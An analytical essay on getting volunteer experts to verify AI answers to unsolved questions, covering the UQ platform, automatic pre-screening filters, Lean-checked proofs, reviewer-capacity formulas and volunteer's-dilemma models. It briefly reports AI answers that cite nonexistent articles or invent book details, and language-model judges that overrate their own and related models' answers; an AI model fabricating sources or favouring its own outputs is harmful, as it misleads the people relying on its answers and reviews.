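# Incentives for expert volunteers to verify AI answers on open platforms

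## How volunteer experts verify AI answers: the case of the UQ platform

Community verification is the checking of AI answers by outside contributors on an open platform, which then publishes their verdicts. People do it because some answers cannot be checked any other way. Developers can compare a language model's answers to school chemistry questions with an answer key, and they can run the software it writes against a set of tests. If a mathematical proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, software can check each step. But these methods do not work for many questions that people care about. Someone may want an ordinary prose proof of a statement nobody has settled, the date when the first overland road joined Sweden to Finland, or the title of a half-remembered story from the 1970s. An AI answer to such a question can be fluent, detailed and wrong, and usually only a person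 who knows the field will notice.

An expert reviewer knows a field well enough to judge whether an answer in it is correct. Reviewers assess candidate answers, which are AI answers that no competent person has yet confirmed or refuted. Some organisations avoid the need for reviewers by choosing problems whose solutions a program can check. Epoch AI, a research institute that tests AI systems, keeps a collection of open mathematical problems of this kind. This approach excludes problems whose solutions a program cannot check.

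UQ, short for Unsolved Questions, is a platform that collects questions people have asked and nobody has answered. A team based largely at Stanford University released it in August 2025. AI models try to answer the questions, automatic filters screen their attempts, and unpaid reviewers assess the remaining answers in a process open to the public (Nie, Liu and colleagues, *UQ*, 2025).

### Where the questions come from

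The team started with about three million unanswered questions from 80 sites on Stack Exchange, a network where volunteers answer each other's questions and vote on the results. They kept only questions that were at least two years old, had no answers at all, and had drawn a minimum number of views and upvotes, which varied by site. This left 33,916. Language models then rated these for clarity, difficulty and whether an objective answer existed, which cut the pool to 7,685. People chose the final 500. On the busiest sites, they mostly took the questions with the most votes. MathOverflow, a site for research mathematicians, supplied 200 of the 500, the more general Mathematics site 108, theoretical computer science 41, and science fiction and fantasy 35.

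Choosing questions this way almost guarantees that reviewers will be hard to find. Each question had drawn hundreds or thousands of views but no answers. A question was also kept only if the model acting as judge estimated the chance that a domain expert could solve it at 70 percent or less. The average estimate fell from 77.8 percent before filtering to 32.2 percent after. In UQ's *All Questions* list, the asker of a question about steering a four-dimensional spacecraft with a single thruster notes that four bounties (reputation points that an asker gives away to attract answers) had brought no response beyond twenty-nine upvotes.

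The UQ platform is based on the assumption that checking an answer is easier than finding one, so people who could not solve a problem, or would not spend the time, might still be able to judge someone else's solution. This is plausible for many problems. But the checker must still be able to follow the solution, and few people may be able to do that for a MathOverflow question in a narrow subfield.

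### The automatic screen

Pre-screening automatically filters candidate answers before any expert sees them. In UQ, OpenAI's language model o3 does this in three stages. It first infers the question from the answer alone and compares the result with the real question. It then checks for errors of fact, arithmetic and logic, and finally assesses whether the answer is correct and complete. The model makes three judgments at each stage, and an answer moves on only if all three are favourable.

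Nie and colleagues tested the pre-screening filter on 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test written by domain experts, because they needed questions with known answers. Of the answers that passed, 31 percent were correct. The filter passed 34 percent of all correct answers, so its false rejection rate (the share of correct answers it wrongly discards) was about 66 percent. The team made it strict deliberately, because experts spend time on every wrong answer that gets through. But the team then sought expert verdicts only on answers that had passed, so a correct answer that failed had little chance of getting one. It is uncertain how far these percentages hold for UQ's own questions, since Humanity's Last Exam is only a stand-in for them.

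The site displays the filter's result next to each answer, partly to save reviewers work, though how much it saves is doubtful. In a small trial on 25 of the questions, people rated the filter's reasoning as sound in 96 to 100 percent of cases for three of the four answering models, but in 76 percent for the fourth, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also the only model with any answers that passed. The filter's reasoning was therefore sound more often when it rejected plainly bad answers than on the batch that contained the answers a person would have to read.

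### What a review involves

Any user can post a review, which appears publicly beside the answer. Reviewers rate the answer's correctness and their own confidence, as in academic peer review. The confidence rating matters because an expert in a neighbouring field can often see that an argument looks right without being able to vouch for it.

The verdicts that Nie and colleagues reprint suggest what checking an answer involves and how much the work varies. OpenAI's o3-pro answered a MathOverflow question about computability theory with a long construction in category theory and a list of references. The reviewer looked up one of the references in the *Proceedings of the American Mathematical Society*, found that no such article existed, and marked the answer incorrect. The published verdict does not discuss the mathematics. Another answer, on whether a standard search method solves a certain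 class of logical formulas quickly, took more work to check. Its reviewer confirmed that a cited paper was real, decided that a different paper fitted the claim better, called a further remark hard to verify, and rejected the answer because it said that nobody knows and so never settled the question.

However, reviewers sometimes accept an answer that says nobody knows. A user of the Mathematics site had asked whether a certain chain of number sets keeps growing forever. The o3-pro answer also called the main question open, and added that a positive answer would follow from Schanuel's conjecture, a famous unproved statement about transcendental numbers. The asker replied at length that the answer was on the mark and suggested how to take it further. UQ counts it as correct, with the note "borderline". The two reviewers applied different standards to the same kind of answer, and a reader who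 sees only the labels would not know this.

A science fiction question shows that an AI answer can be useful without being correct. The asker remembered a man who wakes from suspended animation to find society in ruins, and o3-pro named Wilson Tucker's novel *The Year of the Quiet Sun*. The asker thought this likely. Another user pointed out that the answer's details about the book's length and publication were mostly invented, and the UQ verdict is "incorrect". The team had posted the AI answer on Stack Exchange, but it is no longer there. The asker accepted a human answer that cited it and named the same novel.

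### The incentives that the designers proposed

Nie and colleagues write that the whole evaluation "critically hinges on user contributions", and they suggest a few reasons why users might contribute. One is public attribution, for which the platform "may offer" light signals of reputation, such as badges for active verifiers. They also invite the people who originally asked the questions to check the answers, again with public credit. And they expect that teachers and students will find it instructive to hunt for logical errors and made-up citations, and will write good reviews as a by-product. These reasons are conjectures, which the paper presents using the words "envision" and "hope". The team did not compare versions of the site with and without badges, or different wordings of the invitation.

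Askers have an obvious stake in the answers and already understand their own questions. But they ask because they don't know the answer, so their approval doesn't necessarily mean they have verified it. For example, a physicist who asked how hot a planet would get in orbit around a black hole said that o4-mini's answer looked great and contained enough detail to work out the rest. The physicist found the answer useful, and perhaps sound, but this comment isn't a check of the formulas.

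The chance to learn is a similarly limited incentive for checking answers. A student can discover that a cited article does not exist, but certifying a forty-line argument in algebraic geometry takes someone who already knows too much to learn a lot from it. If educational value does attract volunteers, it should lead to more refutations than confirmations.

Badges from a new site carry little prestige. The experts UQ needs have mostly built their reputations on other sites, which do not want AI answers. When the paper appeared, Mathematics and Science Fiction & Fantasy forbade AI-generated content, and MathOverflow warned that it would probably delete AI-generated mathematics. Those three sites supplied 343 of the 500 questions. UQ is useful because there are few other places to post AI answers to these questions, but the same restrictions mean that a reviewer cannot easily post a verified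 answer on the original site and earn credit for it there. Nie and colleagues expected early participants to be AI hobbyists and researchers more often than experts in the subject at hand.

On the page for *UQ* on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and papers, one reader praised the concept and promised to review some questions. Someone apparently from the team replied, "We really need your help to make our evaluation better!"

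### What the checks found

The team's own count dates from 22 September 2025. For 144 of the 500 questions at least one model had produced an answer that passed pre-screening. People checked answers to 91 of these questions and found a correct one for 10: six in mathematics and one each in physics, statistics, programming and the history of computing. The figures by model, with the sums added, are these (GPT-4o had no answer that passed):

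| Model | Passed pre-screening | Checked by people | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 75 | 46 | 4 |
| o3 | 44 | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 | 10 | 3 |
| o4-mini | 25 | 14 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11 | 5 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| All answers | 193 | 106 | 11 |
| Distinct questions | 144 | 91 | 10 |

The 10 correct answers among the 91 checked do not give the models' success rate. Nie and colleagues attribute the 87 unchecked answers to limited expert availability, and they warn that the checked answers lean towards wrong ones, because it is easier to prove an answer wrong than to prove it right. One false reference can disprove an answer, whereas confirming it means going through every step. The unchecked answers probably contain a larger share of correct ones, but nobody knows how much larger. If all 87 were wrong, 6 percent of the answers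 that passed the screen would be correct; if all 87 were right, 51 percent would be. The shortage of experts therefore made the sample smaller and also biased it against correct answers, which the platform exists to find.

Who checked the answers matters as much for incentives. The paper thanks 24 people by name for verifying answers to their own questions, and two more for general help with verification. At least one verdict of "correct" came from a doctoral student who is also a co-author. The September count therefore comes largely from people whom the team approached or who belonged to it. The paper doesn't report how many askers were invited, so the response rate is unknown, and it doesn't report the time per review. Without such figures, readers cannot calculate UQ's verification throughput, the number of candidate answers that receive a reliable expert verdict in a given time. The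 24 names do show that asking people directly to check answers to their own questions can work, even when some of them are established researchers and the reward is at most a line in the acknowledgments.

### The site nine months later

On 23 June 2026, UQ's *About Unsolved Questions* page still reported 10 solved questions. The leaderboard had two new entries, including OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5 had more answers past pre-screening than any other model, at 88, but none had been verified.

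A zero of this kind could mean that experts rejected all 88 answers or that nobody looked at them. UQ labels rejected answers "Failed Human Verification", as it does for one about the digits of an enormous number, and labels answers still waiting "Needs Human Verification". At least one of the 88 was still waiting in May 2026. It was GPT-5's answer, dated 2 September 2025, to a 2022 question about which functions one can build from ordinary arithmetic, exponentiation and rounding down, and it had zero human reviews. The leaderboard does not separate rejected answers from waiting ones, so it does not show the status of the other 87.

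In that single case, an o3-pro answer to the same question had already passed human verification in August 2025. According to UQ, the o3-pro answer concludes that these functions fall well short of the class the asker had conjectured, and that exponentiation is essential. The GPT-5 answer reaches both conclusions too. Its argument could still be unsound, but the answer may well be correct and get no credit on the leaderboard because nobody had a reason to read it. The question was already solved, so a second confirmation would have added little for the asker or a reviewer.

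The page also lists zero human reviews for the o3-pro answer that it labels "Human Verified". Either the counter misses some reviews or the verdict came another way, such as through correspondence with the team. If it came another way, the public review form contributed less to verifying answers to the ten solved questions than one would expect from the platform's design.

The count has not changed for nine months. Volunteers may have lost interest, which would be evidence about the strength of the incentives. But the site's news section contains only one item, from August 2025, so the team may instead have stopped writing to experts. In that case, the count would show what happens when nobody is employed to invite them.

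*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026) tested several AI systems on ten research-level problems that had come up in mathematicians' own work, and published referee reports on the AI solutions. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences (FAS), human referees reviewed every answer and graded it as flawless, publishable with minor or major revisions, or rejected. For answers that needed revisions, they also recorded whether the problem was in the mathematics or the citations. Reviewing every answer is possible when the batch is small and closed and referees have been recruited. The referees also had an easier task than UQ's reviewers, because each problem already had a human solution. UQ had 193 answers and no solutions to compare them with, and its reviewing was open to volunteers.

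### What a reviewer might get in return

The proposals for UQ cover only some of what could motivate an expert. The most obvious reward is credit, such as a badge, a rank or a name on a page. Credit without money is a symbolic reward, and the clearest example UQ has delivered is the list of 24 names in the acknowledgments. Another reward is learning about the subject or about how AI systems go wrong. The asker of the question about number sets told the team that visiting unanswered questions had been "a great avenue of learning".

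Access means getting something that one would otherwise have to wait for or do without. For an asker, it can be the answer to a question that has gone unanswered for years; for others, it might be early use of a model or the data. Career value is credit recognised outside the platform, such as co-authorship of a paper or a CV line that a hiring committee will count. UQ's list includes neither career value nor money, though career value may matter more to a young researcher than any badge. Obligation is the sense of owing a review to a person, a community or a discipline. An asker may feel it after receiving a serious attempt at an old question, and so may a mathematician who does not want false proofs left uncorrected.

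An asker who replied might have wanted the answer, the credit, or the conversation, or just to be polite. These motives overlap, and the UQ record does not contain enough information to separate them.

### Why evidence from other volunteer work needs care

There is so little evidence from verifying AI answers itself that most of what we can learn about these rewards comes from similar activities, such as editing Wikipedia, refereeing for journals and answering strangers' questions online. Three features of AI answers make the comparison risky.

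The supply of AI answers is almost unlimited. A manuscript or an encyclopaedia article takes its author days or months, which limits the number that reviewers face, but an AI answer takes very little effort to produce. GPT-5 alone added 88 answers to the 193 that had already passed UQ's screen, an increase of 46 percent, and the number of solved questions did not change. A thank-you message that makes volunteers a fifth more active would be a good result on Wikipedia, but it would make little difference on a platform where the next model release can enlarge the queue by half. Volunteers may also feel differently about working through a queue they know will never end, and studies of human-written material provide little evidence about that.

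In 2025, people checked 106 AI answers on UQ and found 95 of them wrong, even though all had already passed an automatic filter. A UQ reviewer therefore usually ends up refuting something no person ever believed, which is less satisfying than improving an article, as a Wikipedia editor usually does. A dishonest reviewer who marked every answer incorrect without reading it would have agreed with 90 percent of the verdicts, and a badge for the number of reviews would have rewarded that person more than a careful one. The failure rate comes from mid-2025 models and a sample that leans towards failures, so it should change as models improve. A higher share of correct answers would make the work more rewarding but also slower, because confirming an answer takes longer than refuting one.

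Companies may also profit from volunteers' checks. UQ's leaderboard ranks commercial models by the number of solutions that people have verified, so each favourable verdict promotes the firm behind the model. Published verdicts can also help developers improve their systems. An expert who would gladly correct an encyclopaedia for free may object to doing unpaid quality control for a large technology company, or may want a fee for it. The same objection applies to journal refereeing, which scholars have long done without pay for commercial publishers. Refereeing is therefore probably a closer comparison than Wikipedia, although referees can expect colleagues to return the favour and AI developers offer no such exchange.

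## Models of capacity: how many answers a limited pool of experts can check

Verification throughput depends on how many reviewers a platform has, how many hours each of them gives, how long a review takes, and how many reviews an answer needs before its verdict is reliable:

answers settled per month = (reviewers × hours per reviewer) / (hours per review × reviews per answer)

A hypothetical platform with 50 expert reviewers who each give two hours a month has 100 hours of review time a month. If a review takes four hours and each answer needs two reviews, each answer takes eight hours, and the pool can settle 12.5 answers a month. UQ had 87 questions with answers that had passed its screen but that nobody had checked. This pool would need about seven months to settle one answer for each question, if no new answers came in.

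These inputs are illustrative, but four hours a review is realistic. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists assess human and AI reviews of scientific papers, which took 469 hours for 109 assessments, or 4.3 hours each. For their ten mathematical problems, Abouzaid and Srivastava brought 30 referees together for two days to grade 39 AI solutions, with at least two reports on each. If everyone worked two eight-hour days, each report took at most about six hours on average. Each referee graded several solutions to the same problem, so they had to learn the background only once. A platform can save time the same way by giving one reviewer all the answers to a question.

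The number of reviews per answer is harder to settle, because experts disagree. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has twice sent a sample of papers to two separate committees, and both times the second committee rejected about half of what the first had accepted. Referees who grade proofs also disagree often, though one would expect more agreement about correctness than about merit. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, needed undisputed verdicts for a test set and started with 39 graded solutions. They dropped one system's answers, which were full of errors, and kept only the solutions on which the referees agreed, 16 of the remaining 30 or so. Some of the disagreements may have been mild, since the referees chose among four grades. Still, if nearly half of all answers need a third review, the invented platform settles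 about ten a month instead of 12.5.

### Recruits, dropouts and the size of the pool

The 50 reviewers will not stay forever. If a fixed number join each month and a fixed share leave, the pool stops changing when the two flows are equal:

steady number of reviewers = monthly recruits / monthly dropout rate

A platform that recruits ten people a month and loses 20 percent of its pool each month sustains 50 reviewers. At that rate, 80 percent of recruits remain after one month and 26 percent after six. The average reviewer stays five months, gives ten hours and completes two and a half reviews, enough to settle barely more than one answer. Recruiting a busy specialist therefore yields very little unless the specialist stays.

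Halving the dropout rate to 10 percent eventually doubles the pool to 100 and the throughput to 25 answers a month. Doubling recruitment would do the same. The pool grows slowly after retention improves, from 50 to 86 in the first year, but shrinks faster when recruitment stops. At 20 percent dropout, a pool of 50 with no new recruits falls to about seven people in nine months. UQ's count of solved questions stood still for the same length of time. A shrinking pool is only one possible explanation, because nobody has published UQ's reviewer numbers.

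A constant dropout rate is a simplification, because volunteers often leave soon after joining, while the few who remain may stay for years. In that case a small core does most of the checking, and a platform can learn little from the average rate about how to keep those volunteers.

Ten hours per expert is close to what real projects get. The 45 scientists who worked with Kim and colleagues gave 10.4 hours each on average. Many of these scientists appear to be among the paper's more than fifty authors, so their reward was probably larger than anything UQ offered.

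### When answers arrive faster than experts can check them

Suppose 20 candidate answers arrive every month and the pool settles 12.5. The backlog grows by 7.5 a month and reaches 90 after a year and 180 after two. If reviewers take answers in order of arrival, an answer posted at the end of the first year waits seven months for a verdict, and one posted a year later waits more than fourteen. The backlog keeps growing as long as answers arrive faster than the pool settles them. If a weekend drive clears 50 answers, the backlog returns to its previous size in less than seven months.

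Long waits might discourage human authors from submitting, but AI answers cost too little for waits to discourage the people who submit them. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes an AI agent that took part in the test with 30 referees, and reports a cost of about $350 a problem. A single query to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro cost about $12. At that price, someone spending $150 a month could submit enough research-level proofs, some of them correct, to take up all of the 50 reviewers' capacity.

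Scientific conferences have a milder version of this problem. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, count 30,709 submissions to NeurIPS in 2026. At their working figure of three two-hour reviews per submission, reviewing them all would take about 184,000 expert hours. They simulated the limits that conferences are now adopting and found that these save little time. One conference's rule for first-time authors would cut reviewing hours by about 4 percent. In their preferred process, one named author of each submission reads other submissions, so the number of readers grows with the number of papers. Readers first rank short summaries, and only the finalists get full reviews. In the simulation this takes 3.4 hours per paper instead of six, but the result depends on assumptions about how well people judge papers from summaries, which they had no measurements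 of.

A platform for AI answers could copy the central idea and ask whoever posts an answer to review another. But a paper's author usually knows the field, while someone who pastes an open problem into a chatbot may not. The number of people posting would grow with the number of answers, but the number of competent reviewers might not grow at all.

It is easier to penalize people for submitting wrong answers. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that in the third round of the same mathematical test, an incorrect solution could receive a negative score, while a blank one received zero. This gave developers a reason to withhold doubtful proofs that a referee would otherwise have had to read. UQ's leaderboard counts verified solutions, so a developer loses nothing there by submitting everything that passes the screen.

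### Shortages that a total conceals

Experts in one field cannot check answers in another, so a platform can have enough reviewers overall and still build up a backlog. Suppose that 45 of the 50 reviewers work in combinatorics and five in computability theory, and that five answers arrive in each field every month. The combinatorics group can settle 11.25 answers a month, and the computability group 1.25. Their combined capacity of 12.5 exceeds the ten answers that arrive, but the platform issues only 6.25 verdicts a month. The computability backlog grows by 45 answers a year, and adding ten combinatorialists would not slow that growth.

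Abouzaid and Srivastava asked each problem's author to suggest qualified referees, and after several rounds of invitations they had three for every problem. Their 30 referees were therefore ten separate pools of three. For a platform whose questions are as narrow as UQ's, the useful measure of capacity is the number of fields with at least two willing reviewers, and a general appeal for volunteers may not increase it.

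### How many answers experts read to find a correct one

Throughput counts all verdicts, but most verdicts on hard questions are refutations, so someone who wants correct answers needs to know how many answers experts must read for each correct one they find. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for this number. Fan Nie also led the work on UQ.

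If 5 percent of 1,000 candidate answers are correct, experts without a filter must read all 1,000 to find the 50 correct ones, or 20 answers for each correct one. A pre-screening filter with a false rejection rate of 5 percent keeps 47.5 of the correct answers on average. If it also removes 60 percent of the 950 wrong answers, 380 wrong answers remain, and experts read 427.5 answers in total, or nine for each correct one. If it removes 90 percent, 95 wrong answers remain, and experts read three answers for each correct one.

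In general, let p be the share of correct answers, FNR the false rejection rate and TNR (true negative rate) the share of wrong answers that the filter removes. For each answer submitted, p(1 − FNR) correct answers and (1 − p)(1 − TNR) wrong ones reach the experts. Dividing the sum of the two by the correct part gives

answers reviewed per correct answer = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / (p(1 − FNR))

The value of a filter depends heavily on how good the answers are to begin with. With the false rejection rate held at 5 percent, the formula gives these numbers of answers reviewed per correct one:

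| Share of answers that are correct | No filter | Filter removes 60% of wrong answers | Filter removes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 42.7 | 11.4 |
| 5% | 20 | 9 | 3 |
| 20% | 5 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

If 5 percent of answers are correct, the hypothetical platform's 50 reviewers find a correct one about every seven weeks without a filter, and about four a month with the better filter. Without a filter, the platform would need about 330 reviewers to match that rate.

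The formula counts every answer as equal work, although refuting one is often quicker than confirming one. A filter probably removes the easiest wrong answers to refute first, so those that remain should take longer on average, and the filter reduces experts' hours by a smaller proportion than it reduces the number of answers. Such answers appeared in the mathematical test, where referees reported that AI solutions often treated the routine parts of a proof in meticulous detail and passed over the hardest step with a phrase like "standard arguments".

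The formula also doesn't measure how many correct answers a filter discards. UQ's pre-screening in 2025 is an example. With the most precise filter that Nie and colleagues tried, 40 percent of the answers that passed were correct, so experts would read 2.5 answers for each correct one. The three-stage filter that UQ adopted reached 31 percent, or 3.2 answers. Both figures are far below the nine in the example above, but the adopted filter discarded about two thirds of the correct answers. If a platform has more answers than its experts can ever read, this need not reduce the number of correct answers found each month, but many questions stay open although a model has solved them.

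UQ's designers gave two reasons for the low precision. They had chosen test questions so hard that the models rarely answered them correctly, which left few correct answers for the filters to pass. The filters also gave only a yes or a no, with no threshold the team could adjust. The designers also found that language models overrate their own answers and those of closely related models. This is a concern because the site used OpenAI's o3 to screen answers from o3 and o3-pro.

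### OSVerify: propose errors, then check them

Unlike UQ, OSVerify, the filter that Nie, Ye and colleagues built in 2026, puts keeping correct answers ahead of removing wrong ones. The platform first sets the maximum share of correct answers it will accept losing, say 5 percent, and the filter then removes as many wrong answers as it can within that limit.

OSVerify separates finding possible errors from judging them, two jobs that earlier filters had combined. A language model first reads the whole solution, then splits it into two parts and each part into two again, listing suspected errors at every level. The model then sees the problem, the full solution and one suspected error at a time, and decides whether the error is imaginary, real but minor, or serious enough to invalidate the solution. It makes this judgment 16 times for each suspected error. The solution's score is the highest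 share of "serious" votes that any suspected error receives, and the filter rejects the solution if the score reaches a set threshold.

The reasoning is that checking a named error is easier than finding one. The team tested the idea with one model, gpt-oss-120b, on solutions to research-level problems. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged single alleged errors. The two scores are not quite comparable, because the correct verdicts came from human labels for whole solutions and from another AI model for alleged errors.

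The main tests used three sets of mathematical solutions: 108 from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, 200 from a set called Hard2Verify, and 94 from the first two rounds of the test with research-level problems. The comparison was voting, in which the same model judges the whole solution 16 times and the filter counts the votes to reject. With gpt-oss-120b and at most 5 percent of correct solutions lost, the shares of wrong solutions removed were:

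| Test set | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| Research-level | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

On average, OSVerify left experts 46 percent fewer wrong solutions to read than voting did. Training the second step on 1,687 examples of serious and harmless errors increased the reduction to 57 percent. Training helped most on Putnam problems, which also supplied most of the training examples, and slightly worsened the result on Hard2Verify.

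If 5 percent of answers are correct, the research-level results imply that experts would have to read 13.8 answers to find each correct one with voting, 9.4 with OSVerify and 8.5 after training. The method therefore roughly achieves the worked example's figure of nine on research problems. It gets close to three only on competition problems, where volunteer experts are least needed.

Even these figures should be treated with care, because the team chose each threshold on the same solutions it used to measure the result. A platform would have to fix the threshold in advance. The team tried this on the Putnam problems, using 100 other correct solutions for calibration. OSVerify then removed 78 percent of the wrong solutions and wrongly removed two of the 50 correct ones, while voting removed none of the wrong solutions. This is encouraging, but a platform for unsolved questions has no set of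 100 correct answers to calibrate with, and thresholds from competition problems may not suit research.

The samples are also small. The research-level set contains 35 correct solutions, so a limit of 5 percent allows the filter to wrongly reject at most one. In the Putnam set, the correct solutions were official ones and the wrong ones came from AI models, so a filter might have used differences in style to tell them apart. Expert labels also contain mistakes. Annotators with doctoral-level training had marked 42 of the Hard2Verify solutions as correct, but five of those turned out to be wrong when checked again. This is another reason to ask for at least two reviews of an answer.

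The team used weak models, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5-mini, to imitate problems that are too hard for the model checking them. Stronger models might check the same solutions more accurately, but a real platform would also receive answers from stronger models, with subtler errors. These tests can't show which effect would be larger.

The case studies used the strongest models available. OSVerify found errors in all 11 OpenAI preprints it examined, each claiming to solve a central problem, and experts confirmed the errors. The main conclusions held after corrections, so rejecting every paper with a confirmed error would have discarded 11 sound results. A platform therefore has to decide whether "correct" means free of errors or repairable. OSVerify also passed proofs of three open conjectures, and experts then confirmed the proofs. These successes don't show how often it rejects correct proofs.

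### AI reviewers as assistants

Instead of removing answers from the queue, a platform could give the expert a list of suspected errors with each answer, which might shorten the review. The study by Kim and colleagues gives an idea of how good such lists are. Their 45 scientists judged whether 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals were correct, important, and backed by enough evidence from the reviewer.

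Sixty percent of the criticisms from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 met all three standards, compared with 48 percent of those from the best human reviewer of each paper. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro scored about as well as the best human. The comparison may favor the AI reviewers because they could list at most five criticisms per paper. Human reviewers had no limit and listed about nine on average, which left more room for trivial ones. The best human reviewers did better on correctness alone, with 92 percent of their criticisms correct, compared with 82 to 86 percent for the AI models.

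For verification, correctness matters most. If one alleged error in six is false, an expert who receives the list must check every entry and loses some of the time saved to errors that don't exist. The scientists often complained that an AI reviewer had said something was missing when it was in the paper, or had demanded something the field doesn't expect. But a quarter of the AI criticisms raised points that no human reviewer had made, and 82 percent of those were correct. One scientist was impressed that the AI had read the paper's computer code, which the scientist rarely did because it takes so long.

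Criticisms from two different AI reviewers made the same point 21 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for two human reviewers, so a platform shouldn't count three AI reviews as three independent opinions. Kim and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers complement human ones and do not replace them. They didn't measure whether experts work faster with an AI review, which a capacity model would need to include. The scientists in their study were also judging advice on how to improve papers, and a reviewer who has to decide whether an answer is true may use an AI reviewer's criticisms differently.

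### What a proof in Lean leaves for the expert

If an AI system writes its proof in Lean, no expert has to read the argument. The software check removes practically all wrong answers, but it also loses every correct answer that the system could not express in Lean, of which there may be many. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes, for example, how an OpenAI model settled a famous problem about distances between points with an 18-page prose proof. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove from scratch a deep theorem that the prose version could cite.

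*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a test of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with solutions checked entirely in Lean. A program called Comparator accepts a solution only if it proves exactly the given statement, uses only Lean's standard axioms and passes a complete recheck in isolation. Five AI models each tried every problem, with a budget of $300 per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the others solved none. Rejecting the 338 failed attempts took no expert time, whereas human referees would have had to read every purported proof.

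People still had to check that the Lean statements matched the original problems, because a correct proof may answer a slightly different question. Volunteers had already translated most of the problems for a public library. AI translated the other 18, and Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős problems, reviewed each one. An earlier AI system had worked on an Erdős problem involving the "density" of a set, a word with several technical meanings. It disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under another, and the statement remains open under a third. Only someone who knows the subject can judge which meaning Erdős would have cared about.

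Checking statements takes less work than reading proofs, because one check serves every later attempt at the problem. Experts judge novelty and importance only for correct answers, after the proof has passed. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a specialist can still need considerable time to tell a new idea from a rearrangement of old ones. Lean also can't help with most questions outside mathematics, or with mathematics that its library of definitions doesn't yet cover.

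### What incentives can change

Putting the formulas for throughput and for the pool together shows where a reward could act:

answers settled per month = (monthly recruits × hours per reviewer) / (dropout rate × hours per review × reviews per answer)

Invitations, credit and payment can raise the number of recruits and the hours they give, and can lower the dropout rate. If a platform directs them at particular fields, they can also relieve shortages that a total across fields doesn't show. Rewards for careful work might reduce the number of reviews per answer, since people don't need a second opinion on a verdict they trust. The share of wrong answers that pre-screening removes and the false rejection rate both depend on tools. Tools are also more likely than incentives to shorten a review, because a more motivated expert won't follow a hard proof much faster. The share of correct answers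 depends on the developers of the AI models.

Because the inputs multiply, improving any of them by the same proportion has the same effect. A thank-you message that cut monthly dropout from 20 to 18 percent would eventually raise throughput by 11 percent. Replacing voting with OSVerify as the filter for research-level problems would have a larger effect, raising the number of correct answers found by 47 percent if 5 percent of answers are correct.

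Even a perfect filter leaves experts one verdict to give for each correct answer, which is the 1 at the start of the formula. If 1,000 answers arrive each month and 5 percent are correct, experts still have 50 to confirm. At eight hours per answer, that takes 400 hours, four times what the 50 reviewers supply at two hours each. If models improve until half of the answers are correct, confirming them takes 4,000 hours a month, or 2,000 reviewers. As models improve, filters matter less and platforms need more people willing to confirm correct answers.

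## Models of motive: why an expert would volunteer, and when a reward backfires

A published verdict is a public good because even people who did nothing to produce it can read it. An expert who wants to know whether a proof is correct therefore has a reason to wait for a colleague to check it. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes this kind of situation as a game in which a single volunteer can provide something for a whole group.

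Suppose that N experts each value a verdict at b, that checking the answer would cost any of them c, which is less than b, and that one review is enough. They decide at the same moment, without talking to each other. An expert who reviews gets b − c for certain. An expert who doesn't gets b if somebody else reviews, and nothing otherwise. In equilibrium each expert stays out with a probability q that makes the two choices equally good:

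b − c = b(1 − q^(N−1)), so q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1))

The chance that all N stay out is q to the power of N:

chance that nobody reviews = (c/b)^(N/(N−1))

If the effort of checking an answer offsets half the value of the verdict to each expert, the chance that nobody checks is 25 percent with two experts, 46 percent with ten and almost 50 percent with a hundred. Adding experts doesn't help, because each relies on the others. The probability that any given expert checks falls from 50 percent in a group of two to 7 percent in a group of ten. On average, each expert gains b − c, the value of the verdict minus the effort of checking, which is what they would have gained by doing the check themselves.

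In this model, an expert who is the only candidate always reviews, because b is larger than c. A platform should therefore be more likely to get a review if it writes to one expert and says it has asked nobody else than if it posts an open call to a hundred. UQ's record fits this, since direct requests to askers seem to have worked better than the public review form. But askers also want the verdict more than anyone else does, so they could equally have responded because their b is large.

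### Unequal costs and the chance to talk

Real experts don't all face the same cost. Someone who published on the same lemma last year may check a proof in twenty minutes, while a colleague in the next subfield needs two days. In a version of the game for unequal costs, each expert knows only their own cost and reviews if c/b is no larger than the chance that nobody else will. Working through this condition for three cases with the same average cost gives these chances that nobody reviews:

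| Experts | All checks cost half of b | Costs spread evenly from 0.4b to 0.6b | Costs spread evenly from 0 to b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 46% | 38% | 14% |
| 100 | 50% | 40% | 3% |

In a large pool, the chance of getting no review approaches the cost ratio of the expert who can do the check with the least effort. An open call is therefore a good idea for a check that some expert can do with almost no effort, such as spotting an invented reference, but a bad one for checking a forty-page argument that would take anyone a weekend.

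The other doubtful assumption is that experts can't communicate. Diekmann concluded that only the version with free communication has a definite answer to what a rational player should do. On a platform, a button that lets an expert claim an answer for review would be enough, because the others could then rely on that person. A count of finished reviews is less useful because it doesn't show whether somebody has already started.

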